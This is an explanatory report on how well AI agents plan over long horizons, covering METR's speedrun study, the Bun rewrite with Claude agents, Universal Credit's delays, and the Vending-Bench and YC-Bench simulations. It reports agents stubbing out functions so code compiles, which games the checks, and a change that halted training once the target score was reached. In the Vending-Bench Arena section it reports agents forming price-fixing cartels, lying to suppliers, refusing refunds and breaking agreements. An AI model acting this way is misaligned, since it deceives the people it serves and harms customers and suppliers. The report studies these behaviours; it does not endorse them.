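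Six AI models then worked alone to improve on the March 2026 record, a training time of about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on its own running costs and on experiments with 32 graphics processors. The harness prompted the agents to continue because they often stopped after little effort. Training times vary from run to run, so METR retested every claimed improvement more than forty times. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, and cut the training time by about 1.5%. At METR's estimated rate, a person with $10,000 would have cut it by about 4%.

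GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, but largely by rearranging a few settings. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the ideas from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 good enough to accept, but he described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. He rejected some as brittle, including one that stopped training as soon as the score reached the target. His favorite idea was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading the training data, which the agent found by timing the steps in its own logs.

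| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 (METR's estimate) | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

In METR's figures, the expenditure horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work. Quadrupling that cost raises both horizons about fourfold, while cutting it to $1,000 reduces them almost to zero. METR's estimate of the cost is probably too low, since it leaves out background reading and conversations among contributors. If so, the agents compare better with human work than the headline numbers suggest. METR also thinks that its harness was wasteful, with experiments making up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, though it doubts that a cheaper one would have led to much larger speedups. Earlier agents had already contributed to the starting program, so fewer easy improvements were left.

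The result describes agents working alone, and people who use agents well might outperform both agents and people working on their own. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from earlier in November that found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Both findings could be true if agents are much more useful for helping researchers than for working alone, or if the newest models are better.

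There is some evidence for the second explanation. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. All three appear in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which covers 153 runs by 18 models on a related contest about the optimizer, the part of a training program that adjusts the model. Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record in 8.7 days, compared with 39.4% for Opus 4.8 and 8.1% for GPT-5.5. Prime Intellect's scores show that Fable 5 had closed about 41% after the first day, so it kept finding improvements for a week or more. These results can't be converted into an expenditure horizon because the contest differs from METR's, the models ran for different lengths of time, and the figures leave out cost. But they suggest that the early plateau METR saw belonged to particular models.

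### From days to years

The charity director's choice of site is the kind of decision METR's judgement tests are about, because no program can check it, just as no program could check a model's proposed evaluation. If models make worse decisions than people when nothing corrects them quickly, relying on a model should harm her plan more than it would harm a programming job. This is a good reason to count the November results as evidence about plans that last years.

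The judgement tests are weak evidence about long-term planning. Judging philosophical arguments is very different from judging whether a manager will stay for three years, and people who are good at one are often poor at the other. The tests also involve no waiting, and the world doesn't change during them, so they can't show whether a model would notice that an old decision no longer applied or revise a plan at the right moment. A planner with mediocre judgement can partly make up for it by choosing options that are easy to reverse. Good judgement also doesn't guarantee good long-term plans, because an agent could choose an excellent site and then lose the note explaining why.

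The speedrun results show how agents perform with fast feedback, which the judgement tests can't. An agent could learn within minutes whether a change had helped, yet the models that METR tested soon ran out of good ideas. Quick feedback therefore isn't enough to keep an agent improving, at least for those models. It does allow a lot of trial and error, since GPT-5.5 could try 650 versions of a program, while the director can build only one clinic. METR chose the speedrun partly because its results are cheap to check, and notes that the benefit of a new method for training the largest models may appear only after millions of dollars of computing.

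METR lists calendar time among the resources that a time horizon leaves unspecified. The expenditure horizon measures money, labour and computing in dollars, but it doesn't account for time spent waiting. The agents also didn't have to respond to anyone else, because they all started from the same record and it stayed the same until they finished. The human contestants worked for two years while rivals kept setting new records, so an idea that one of them had spent a week on could become worthless overnight.

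## An eleven-day software port and a welfare reform lasting more than a decade

In May 2026, one engineer and up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude translated a large program into another programming language in eleven days. The engineer thinks the job would have taken three people a year. Britain spent more than fifteen years replacing six welfare benefits with one. Both projects took a lot of labour, and the people running them changed their plans many times. But the engineer usually found out about a mistake within hours, while the government often took years to find out.

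### Porting Bun

Bun is a set of tools for running and packaging programs written in JavaScript, the main language of websites. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that he first wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers release the computer's memory by hand. Many of Bun's crashes came from releasing memory twice or using it after its release. Rust, another language, has a compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, that rejects most code containing these mistakes. Sumner had ruled out a rewrite because it would have meant a year without bug fixes or new features. Then he decided to spend a week testing whether a new Claude model could do it.

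Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in presenting the port as a success. Part of his account can be checked. The programmer Willison (2026) searched his own copy of Claude Code, which depends on Bun, and found a Bun version number higher than that of any public release, as one would expect if Anthropic was already shipping the port.

The old program had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. Sumner wanted a mechanical translation that behaved exactly as before, and he spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. Claude wrote up the conclusions as a guide for the other agents. After a trial on three files, Sumner ran about 50 workflows. Each was a scripted loop in which one agent wrote code, two looked for faults in it and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers worked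 in separate context windows and saw the changes without the reasoning of the agent that wrote them.

The agents got feedback from those reviewers, the compiler and the tests. The reviewers checked each piece of code before an agent saved it to the project. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that writing the code took about two days and fixing compiler errors took about twelve hours. Sumner counted about 16,000 of these errors, and the compiler gave the location of each, so the agents could work through them as a list. Bun's tests then checked whether the new program did what the old one was supposed to do. They contained over a million separate checks on each main operating system, and they were written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so they worked unchanged on the Rust version. In two days the number of failing test files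 fell from 972 to 23. A day and a half later every test passed on Linux, and within another day every test passed on Windows.

Sumner changed his procedure several times. Two minutes into the main run, agents began undoing each other's unsaved work, so he banned the commands responsible. Circular dependencies in the code required a new workflow. When he asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced the troublesome functions with empty ones, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. Stress tests crashed the machine. Each problem became apparent quickly, and each time Sumner changed the instructions and left the agents to redo the work. He spent most of the eleven days watching their output for such problems.

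He estimates that the port replaced about a year of work by three engineers who already knew the program. At METR's 167 hours a month, that is roughly 6,000 hours. Nobody timed people doing the port, and nobody would have done it by hand. The Claude usage would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for the speedrun, 6,000 hours of work would cost $900,000. Neither sum includes Sumner's own time or the years that Bun's developers had spent on the tests.

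These 6,000 hours don't amount to a time horizon of 6,000 hours, because the agents succeeded only once, under supervision, and much of the work was split into 1,448 pieces that different workers could do at the same time. The pieces fit together because of the guide, the old program and the tests, all of which existed before the agents wrote any code.

The port introduced 19 known faults, since repaired. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line updated a list inside a debugging check. Zig runs such checks in every version of a program, but Rust removes the kind used here from the version users get, so the list was no longer updated for them. Another fault arose because an agent set the size of a storage block to 64 instead of 2,048, with a comment that a later phase would supply the proper number. No later phase did, and large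 projects ran into the lower limit. This is a small example of the problem with memory files, in that the note existed but nobody came back to it at the right time.

### Universal Credit and its nine changes of plan

In November 2010, the British government proposed to merge six benefits for working-age people, including housing benefit and support for the unemployed, into a single payment called Universal Credit. The Department for Work and Pensions was to move eight million households to it by October 2017. In *From disaster to completion*, a history for the Institute for Government, Timmins (2026) reports that most people who knew about welfare reform thought this timetable fanciful at best.

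By February 2013 the programme was in such trouble with its technology and management that the department all but started again. A year later, when almost a million people should have been receiving the new benefit, fewer than 5,000 were. They were the simplest cases, mostly single unemployed men under 25 without children.

The changes up to 2022 and the reason for each come from *Progress in implementing Universal Credit* (2024), a report by the National Audit Office, which checks public spending for Parliament. The last two rows come from news reports and official statements.

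| Change of plan | New completion date | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | unchanged at first | failures of technology and management |
| 2016 | March 2022 | revised plan after the restart |
| June 2018 | March 2023 | new rules to protect claimants' incomes |
| October 2018 | December 2023 | slower transfers, to check that systems could cope |
| July 2019 | September 2024 | claimants moved across more slowly than forecast |
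| November 2022 | March 2025 | the pandemic, the economy and changes of policy |
| November 2022 | April 2028 | government decision to save about £1 billion |
| April 2024 | March 2026 | government brought the date forward |
| March 2026 | summer 2026 | more time for vulnerable claimants |

That makes nine re-plans, about one every 21 months. Seven pushed the finish back and one brought it forward. The count would be lower if one treated the 2013 restart and the 2016 timetable as a single long revision, or the two decisions of November 2022 as a single re-plan.

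Which?'s consumer guide *DWP legacy benefits due to end by March 2026* covers the acceleration of 2024. As that deadline passed, the department announced that it would keep two of the old benefits open until the end of the summer, according to Nation.Cymru's *DWP extends deadline for benefits switch in effort to help vulnerable claimants*. *Abolition of Legacy Benefits*, a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament in April 2026, then set 30 June as the closing date, with later dates for people who needed someone appointed to act for them. The department has since declared the transfer complete, according to Polish Express's *Zakończyły się dwa świadczenia w UK, z których korzystały miliony osób*. The programme took fifteen and a half years instead of seven.

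Better planning could have prevented some of these delays. The technical failures before 2013 are the clearest example, and the department itself made the forecast behind the 2019 delay. Nobody in 2010 could have planned specifically for a pandemic, though a cautious planner might have left room for some large shock. The three-year postponement announced in November 2022 had little to do with how well the department was managing. The department had planned to start moving sick and disabled claimants to the new benefit in January 2024, but the Treasury asked it for ways to spend less on benefits, and ministers chose to leave those claimants on an old benefit that would cost the state less. Ministers would have given the same instruction to an AI system in charge of the transfers.

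### How late the evidence came

The reform's main economic purpose was to get more people into work, and the department set a target of 200,000. In 2018 the auditors concluded that the department would never be able to measure this increase, because it couldn't separate the benefit's effect from other influences on employment. The department did measure a narrower effect, by comparing new Universal Credit claimants with similar people on the old unemployment benefit and checking who had found work within six months.

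The results were encouraging but slow to arrive. A 2017 study of claims up to April 2015 found a gain of four percentage points for single people without children. A later study, using data from early 2018, found a gain of two points. The department's study of single parents also used data from early 2018 and found a gain of five points, but it was not finished until February 2024. That was more than thirteen years after the proposal, and the study still covered only the first six months of each claim.

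No later study of this kind is possible, because the department had closed the old benefits to new claimants and there was hardly anyone left to compare with. For the same reason, and because the pandemic changed who was claiming, the department can no longer say how much the reform saves in benefit payments or through less fraud and error. The rollout removed the evidence that could have shown whether the reform was a good idea. The director of the medical charity has a milder version of this problem, since once she opens the clinic on one site she will never see how it would have done on the other.

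Early evidence could also be misleading, and a planner who judged the reform by its 2018 costs might have abandoned it just before they fell. Scottish Housing News' *Damning report finds Universal Credit ‘may never deliver value for money’*, on the auditors' 2018 report, gave the running cost as £699 per claim, compared with an aim of £173 by 2024–25. On the department's later figures, which may define the cost slightly differently, it fell from £593 in April 2018 to £195 in April 2023.

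Other errors surfaced faster but still took a long time to correct. The department first assumed that 3% of households would fail to claim the new benefit after being told by letter that their old one would stop. In its first test, 51 of 499 claimants (about 10%) didn't claim, nearly all of them recipients of tax credits. The department published lessons from the test in January 2023 and began the national rollout in April with tax-credit households. In November it raised the assumption to 26% for people who received only tax credits. By December, 31,500 households had lost their old benefit without claiming the new one, 21% of the cases closed by then. Some had decided that the money wasn't worth the trouble, but the National Audit Office found that the department couldn't tell them apart from people who had wanted to claim and failed.

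The department took even longer to correct its mistake for people whose old benefits it had wrongly stopped. They had moved to Universal Credit and couldn't go back even after winning their appeals. In 2020 a tribunal recognised that some of them had lost money. In May 2026 the department launched a scheme to compensate them, according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

### Re-planning across budgets and elections

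Sumner could change his plan whenever he noticed a problem, and agents running the simulated company in CEO-Bench can revise theirs every week. But a government department has to wait for the people whose agreement it needs, and they decide on their own schedules. Parliament has to pass regulations, the Treasury decides around annual budgets, and an election can replace every minister at once.

These dates affected the quality of the decisions as well as their timing. The department estimated the £1 billion saving quickly for the government's 2022 Autumn Statement. It used a simplified model and some assumptions that it couldn't update in time, and it left out the cost of starting the transfers again in 2028. Seventeen months after the Statement, ministers cancelled most of the delay. By then the department had considered moving these claimants earlier, while it still had the existing programme's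 staff and expertise.

People were also slow to pass on bad news. According to Timmins, Iain Duncan Smith, the minister responsible, appeared before a parliamentary committee in July 2013 without mentioning the restart five months earlier. In September, on the day the auditors made the restart public, he was still telling the House of Commons that the programme would finish on time and within budget. Parliament had to wait for the technology to fail and then for the minister to admit it. An AI system could shorten the second delay if it reported problems promptly, or lengthen it if it depended on officials who had reasons to keep quiet.

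In 2014 Rachel Reeves, then in opposition, calculated that at its current pace the transfer of claimants would take more than a thousand years. A decade later she was chancellor in the government that finished it. Stephen Brien, who had advised Duncan Smith, thinks the programme might have been stopped if its worst technical and political troubles had come at the same time, which would mean it survived partly by luck.

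Everyone who started such a programme may have left by the time it ends, so somebody has to keep a record of why they made each choice. An AI agent may have an advantage here because it doesn't retire or change departments. But its developer would probably replace the underlying model several times in fifteen years, and each new model would have to rely on notes from earlier ones, much as a new minister relies on the files.

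### Why faster work doesn't remove the wait

A simple formula separates the time that faster workers can save from the time they can't:

calendar time = labour / (speed × parallel workers) + unavoidable waiting

Speed is the number of hours of ordinary human labour that one worker does in an hour. Suppose a project needs 10,000 hours of labour and 24 months of waiting for things like permits or trial results. One person working 167 hours a month needs 60 months for the labour, so the project takes 84 months, or seven years. A worker who is 50 times faster does the labour in 200 hours, about 1.2 months, so the project takes a little over 25 months.

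So a fiftyfold increase in speed makes the whole project only 3.3 times faster. An infinitely fast worker would save just five weeks more, whereas halving the wait would save a year. Adding people runs into the same limit. Ten people working at normal speed would finish in 30 months, less than five months after the system that is 50 times faster than one person. In computing, Amdahl's law describes this limit for calculations that can't be fully split among processors.

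The Bun port involved almost no unavoidable waiting. Sumner's figure of 6,000 hours of labour, completed in 264 hours, implies that the agents together did the work of about 23 engineers working day and night, or about a third of an engineer per agent if all 64 ran throughout. The true figure per agent is higher because 64 was the peak, but the speed seems to have come mostly from running many agents around the clock.

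Some of the waiting in the welfare reform was built into the process, because each household had three months to apply after its letter arrived and extra labour would not have shortened that period. Whether a wait is unavoidable also depends on who is planning. The department could not change the decision to wait until 2028, but ministers had the power to change it and did so.

The formula can overestimate or underestimate the total time. Work can often continue during a wait, and cheap labour could let a planner run five trials side by side instead of one after another, or prepare in advance for each way a vote might go. But every re-plan can add a wait that nobody had counted. The department began testing its method of transferring claimants in Harrogate in 2019, stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and started again in 2022.

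### Errors and repair over 150 decisions

Suppose a planner makes one important decision a week for 150 weeks, just under three years, and has a 98% chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting all of them right is 0.98 to the power of 150, or about 5%. If the planner notices and repairs nine errors in ten, only 0.2% of decisions leave a lasting error, and the chance of having no lasting errors is 0.998 to the power of 150, or about 74%. The planner makes three mistakes on average in both cases, so the whole improvement comes from repair.

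A planner can't repair an error until evidence of it arrives, so if that evidence is delayed, errors made near the end of the plan can't be repaired before it is over. With a delay of a year, errors in the first 98 decisions can still be repaired but errors in the last 52 can't, and the chance of finishing with no unrepaired error is 0.998^98 × 0.98^52, or about 29%.

| Feedback delay | Chance that no error lasts |
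|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| 26 weeks | 46% |
| 52 weeks | 29% |
| 104 weeks | 11% |

The table's figures are still optimistic, because they assume a repair rate of nine in ten however old an error is. In practice, errors become harder to repair as other decisions come to depend on them and some opportunities to correct them disappear. If the planner could repair only half of all errors because it found them late, the chance would be 22% even if it found every one before the end.

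All these figures treat the decisions as independent, so that one mistake doesn't change the probability of another, but real mistakes share causes. If all 150 decisions rested on a single belief that had a 98% chance of being true, and nothing else could go wrong, the plan would succeed 98% of the time. Shared causes can therefore make a flawless plan more likely than it would be if the decisions were independent. They also make mistakes harder to correct, because a planner misled by a false belief will tend to interpret later evidence in light of it.

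Sumner tried to weaken this link by hiding the author's reasoning from the reviewers. But the author and reviewers were copies of the same model, which may be why so many of the remaining faults involved code that looked correct in both languages. Letting the same model try again often didn't help on METR's tasks either.

Requiring that no error last is also too strict. Bun shipped with 19 faults, and Universal Credit reached eight million people after a failed start. Plans fail because of errors they can't recover from, and planners have some control over how many of those there are. Sumner risked a week on his trial and could have thrown the result away. The department moved claimants across in stages, which slowed the move but kept many of its mistakes local.

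### Jaques's time-span of discretion

Long before anyone measured AI systems in hours of labour, the Canadian psychoanalyst Elliott Jaques measured people's jobs in calendar time. He developed the "time-span of discretion" in the 1950s while studying the Glacier Metal Company in London. It is the longest period someone in a job must rely on her own judgement before her manager can tell whether the work was good enough. He measured it by finding the task in the job with the most distant target date. A machine operator's time-span might be a day, and the head of a large company's might be ten years or more.

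By Jaques's measure, the programmer's job has a time-span of at most two days, and the charity director's has a time-span of three years. The agents that ported Bun did thousands of hours of work, but reviewers, the compiler or tests checked nearly all of it within days, so by the same measure the agents had very little discretion.

Jaques also argued that the time-span indicates how complex a job is, that people's sense of fair pay follows it, and that each person has a capacity for long tasks which develops predictably with age. The last two claims are the most disputed. The first has obvious counterexamples, since some tasks are slow without being complex. A forester who plants oaks waits many decades for the result, while a surgeon learns within hours whether an operation has gone wrong, yet few people would call forestry the harder job.

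The measurement is also unreliable because it depends on the target date a manager gives, and target dates can be unrealistic. In 2010 the officials in charge of Universal Credit had a seven-year task on paper, though few experts believed they would meet the date. A manager who asks for monthly progress reports may shorten the period of discretion without changing the target. And when ministers leave office long before their reforms take effect, no single job covers the whole of a fifteen-year responsibility.

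The main difficulty in using Jaques's measure to judge AI systems is that it records the responsibility an organisation gives someone, not how often people in such a job succeed. Anyone can give an agent a task with a target date three years away, but this shows only how much they trust the agent, not whether it will succeed. A calendar-time version of METR's time horizon would also need a success rate, and the first results for three-year tasks would take three years to arrive.

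## Vending-Bench 2 and YC-Bench: a simulated business run for a year

Vending-Bench 2 and YC-Bench each put an agent in charge of a small business for one simulated year. A program controls the customers, suppliers and calendar, and skips ahead whenever the agent has finished making decisions, so researchers can see how a year-long plan turns out without waiting a year. They can then run the same year with another model. Some of the suppliers or clients cheat, which hardly ever happens in METR's suite, and a mistake can leave the agent short of money months later.

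### A vending machine in San Francisco

*Vending-Bench 2* is a simulation by Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, including real shops. The agent starts with $500 and a vending machine on a San Francisco street. It searches the internet for wholesalers, negotiates with them by email and orders goods, which arrive at a storage room. It then stocks the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. The site costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

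The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, which Andon Labs averages over five runs. Unsold stock doesn't count toward the score, so a sensible agent stops ordering as the end approaches. It also has no reason to please customers to win sales the following year.

The original Vending-Bench, from 2025, became known for the way agents broke down. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) lists repetitive loops, invented facts and legal threats among the earlier benchmark's findings, and notes that models rarely recovered from a loop. In one run, a Claude model tried to report the $2 daily fee to the FBI as cybercrime. Such breakdowns are a bad sign for long plans, because an agent that rereads its own messages may treat an early misunderstanding as fact for the rest of the year.

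Version 2 gave agents better tools for notes and reminders but made the simulated business harder to run. Suppliers may quote absurd prices or change the terms after agreeing to them, deliveries arrive late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agents' failures were more ordinary than in the first version. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. It paid one before receiving an order specification, then found that the supplier had gone out of business, and it bought cans of soda at $2.40 each.

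Andon Labs sees two traits in the best models. They use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of getting worse, and they get goods cheaply by haggling persistently or finding better suppliers. Steady tool use is close to what people mean by staying coherent, while buying cheaply is an ordinary commercial skill. A model that improved only at haggling would score higher without planning any better.

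The table gives average final balances, with the month in which the model or its score appeared.

| Model | Date | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | just under $5,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | $7,524 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,515 |
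| GPT-6 Sol | September 2026 | $14,428 |
| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | $9,235 |

The last three scores come from *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), for which Andon Labs ran each model six times. Doroshenko, who collects benchmark results in a newsletter, recorded GPT-5.5's score in April, when the model ranked third of 35. Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, so newer models don't always do better. Andon Labs gives margins of error of roughly $1,000 to $2,100 for the four leading models on its main table, so the $245 gap between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 means very little, while Astra's lead over both is probably real.

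Andon Labs fits a straight line through the record scores, which rise by about $822 a month. METR's time horizon grows exponentially instead, though with so few record-setting models, an exponential curve might fit these scores about as well. Scores still seem to have plenty of room to rise. Epoch AI reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year, four times Astra's balance. This is not a measured human score, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

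### Rivals at the same location

In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade and send money, but each is scored on its own balance, so it has to deal with rivals who respond to its plan. Competition also reduces profits. Claude Opus 5 earned $11,182 on its own but about $7,000 in the Arena.

The agents fought mainly over prices. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, as Futurism reported, and steered its competitors towards expensive suppliers. In April, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds, according to Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5 and who was citing Andon Labs (Blockchain.News, *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.8 still joined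 cartels, but it did so less often than its predecessors and earned less, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

The contest that drew the most attention took place in July 2026 between Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400, Opus 5 second with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 third with about $3,200. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 when it ran a machine with no competitors, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) presents that figure as the model's earnings against these rivals.

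The business magazine Inc. Russia describes how one price agreement collapsed. Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost them $1.50 a bottle, for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it matched the new price the next day. Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5, although Sol had broken the agreement first. Management sent an automatic reply and did nothing, as it did with every complaint. Over six runs, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one.

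Breaking an agreement like this brings a gain the next day, and any loss comes later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three machines sell 30 bottles a day and share the sales equally when their prices match. Each agent then earns 10 × $0.65 = $6.50 a day under the agreement. An agent that undercuts the others by a cent takes all 30 sales that day and earns $19.20, a gain of $12.70. If the others match the new price and prices stay there, each earns $6.40 a day, and the agent that broke the agreement is still ahead after four months. But if a price war follows and prices settle at $1.60, each earns $1 a day, and the gain is gone within three days. The agent can't tell which will happen when it cuts its price, because that depends on how its rivals respond. Keeping the agreement would not have been good conduct either, since customers paid for it and price-fixing is illegal. TechRepublic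 reports that Opus 5 recognised at one point that its plans might violate American competition law, and later proposed similar ones anyway.

The contest gives little evidence that either cheating or honesty is more profitable. The agent that broke the most agreements finished second, about $400 behind the winner, a gap that could easily be chance over six runs. Refunds made even less difference. Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54 in total and Sol refunded $655, so if both sums cover all six runs, refusing refunds saved Opus 5 about $108 a run, or 1.5% of its balance. In one run Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests had no clear penalty. That may have been correct in the simulation, because management never stepped in and scoring stopped at the end of the year. A real shop that behaved this way might slowly lose customers and face a regulator years later. The Arena includes hardly any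 such consequences, so it can't show whether an agent would give up money now to avoid them. The models also knew that they were in a simulation.

In a few cases, models planned further ahead than the next day's sales. Opus 5 began selling wholesale and offered competitors discounts if they kept their retail prices where it wanted them. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so it could dictate the competitor's prices. Both plans meant a smaller profit now for control later, and both depended on guessing how competitors would behave. In the September contest, Andon Labs found no collusion between GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5, though all three deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games.

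### A start-up with dishonest clients

He and colleagues admire Vending-Bench but object that its decisions have immediate consequences. An agent that sets the wrong price sees sales drop the next day and can then correct it. It could run such a business well for a year, or for ten, by reacting to the previous day's figures without planning ahead. The length of the simulation is therefore a poor guide to how long feedback is delayed.

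The objection is sound for prices, which are among the agent's most frequent decisions, but less convincing for suppliers. He et al. also claim that agents in Vending-Bench know who the adversaries are before committing to them, yet in version 2 a supplier can agree to one thing and deliver another. Even the effect of a price change can be unclear, because a drop in sales might be due to rain.

In YC-Bench, published in April 2026, the agent runs a simulated start-up with eight employees and $200,000. It chooses jobs from a market, each with a fixed payment and a deadline, and assigns staff to them. A missed deadline costs 35% of the advertised payment and damages the company's reputation. Every completed job makes the employees who worked on it more productive but also raises their salaries, so the payroll can only grow. If the money runs out, the run ends in bankruptcy.

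About a third of the six clients are dishonest. When the agent accepts a job from one of them, the amount of work at least triples and the deadline becomes nearly impossible to meet. The agent can't identify these clients from the client list or from the payments they offer, which are attractive. It sees only the last 20 turns of its history, so it can keep older information only by writing it in a scratchpad file that the program shows it on every turn.

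Each job an agent completes for an honest client builds that client's trust. Higher trust cuts the work that the client's later jobs require, by up to half, and opens up better-paid jobs. Working for one client slightly lowers trust with all the others, so an agent that spreads its jobs evenly never builds much trust with any client.

A rough calculation from the default settings shows why trust matters. Salaries start at about $47,000 a month, so the initial capital would cover a little over four months of pay. All eight employees working on average-sized jobs finish seven or eight a month, which bring in about $47,000 at the average payment. The company barely breaks even, and every completed job raises its wage bill. At full trust, the same staff finish about fifteen such jobs a month and bring in about $95,000. The calculation leaves out penalties, productivity gains and the higher payments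 that come with a better reputation, but it shows how a company can go from stagnation to a large monthly profit without hiring anyone. In He and colleagues' results, the successful companies pulled away from the rest after about 60 simulated days.

### What the twelve models did

He and colleagues ran 12 models on three seeds each. A seed is a number that fixes a simulation's random details, such as which jobs appear, so every model faced the same three versions of the year. On average, three models finished with more than $1 million, two made a smaller profit, and seven ended below their starting $200,000. The table covers the three leaders and three models whose mistakes the researchers examined in detail.

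| Model | Average final funds | Bankruptcies in 3 runs | Notes written per 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.27 million | 0 | 5.6 |
| GLM-5 | $1.21 million | 0 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | over $1 million | 0 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $103,000 | 2 | 4.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | $14,000 | 2 | 0.4 |

Use of the scratchpad was the strongest predictor of success. Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote its notes about 34 times per run. It recorded how long jobs actually took, then added a rule to take one job at a time, and by about turn 25 had listed clients to avoid. In two-thirds of all runs, the model never mentioned avoiding any client. The three leading models took jobs from dishonest clients at a quarter of the next best model's rate.

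The notes may not have caused the success, though, since a stronger model probably takes better notes and also plays better for other reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote notes more often than GLM-5 and went bankrupt twice. Agents also acted against their own correct notes, which were in front of them on every turn. In one run, Sonnet 4.6 used its seventh turn to write down a correct formula for checking whether the staff could finish a job in time, along with a rule to take one job at a time, and on the eighth turn it accepted four jobs without inspecting them. Grok 4.20 noted that it had a month's money left and then accepted work from a client for whom it had never succeeded. Even Opus 4.6 took a job in August from a client on its own list.

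A longer memory didn't solve the problem. When He et al. let four models see more of their own history, three did best with 30 turns and one with 20, and all four did worse with longer histories. This fits Anthropic's warning that performance declines as the context window fills.

He and colleagues attribute 47% of bankruptcies to dishonest clients. Their results list 14 bankruptcies in 36 runs, and no whole number out of 14 comes to 47%, so they probably counted something else, such as failed jobs. A large share of the failures happened instead because agents assigned people who could not have finished in time, or divided them among so many jobs that each one ran late. The agents had all the numbers they needed to avoid this, so these were errors of arithmetic or attention rather than foresight.

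The twelve models date from early 2026 or earlier. Scores on Vending-Bench 2 have risen since then, so the newest models would probably score higher on YC-Bench too.

### How late the evidence comes in YC-Bench

YC-Bench only partly answers the objection it raises to Vending-Bench, because detecting a dishonest client depends more on checking carefully than on waiting for results. The default settings give each job a deadline of seven to ten days, so an agent that has picked a dishonest client learns within a week and a half that the job has failed. The leading models compared the amount of work before and after accepting a job and noticed the increase immediately. Even an agent that had forgotten everything could look up how many jobs had succeeded and failed for each client. The instructions recommend doing this and warn that some clients are unreliable.

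The benefits of trust take longer to appear. The work shrinks noticeably after about five jobs for one client, and the difference shows in the accounts after about two months. Over-staffing has a similar delay, since a few extra people on a job do no visible harm until the raised salaries have piled up. Building trust and keeping teams small can therefore mean accepting a worse result now for a better one later, and Vending-Bench has fewer such choices. But YC-Bench's instructions explain both effects at the outset, and the agent can look up its trust with each client at any time, so it doesn't need to wait for the results to know what to do.

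Nobody actually waits out a delay in a simulation, and Claude Opus 4.6 got through a year in about 70 minutes on average. For the agent, a delay consists of what happens between a decision and its result, so turns are a better measure of it than days. Opus 4.6's rate of note-taking implies about 600 turns in a run, so its 20-turn history covered roughly twelve simulated days. A failed job would usually end while the decision to accept it was still in view. Sixty days is about 100 turns, five times what the agent could see, so it would have needed its notes or the program's records to connect its growing profits with its choice of client. YC-Bench does test the ability to make that connection, and a real delay of two years would demand much more of the same ability.

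Simulated time also leaves out much of what makes real delay hard. In YC-Bench, each client stays honest or dishonest all year, so an agent that works out the right policy in February can follow it through December. He and colleagues acknowledge that the only disruptions come from dishonest clients and that the agent can't hire or fire anyone. The director of the medical charity, by contrast, has to plan for changes in the town, the landowner's position and the licensing rules before her clinic is finished. Running the simulation for longer would add decisions but would not, by itself, make evidence arrive later. The same caution applies to CEO-Bench, a simulated software company that agents run for 500 days.

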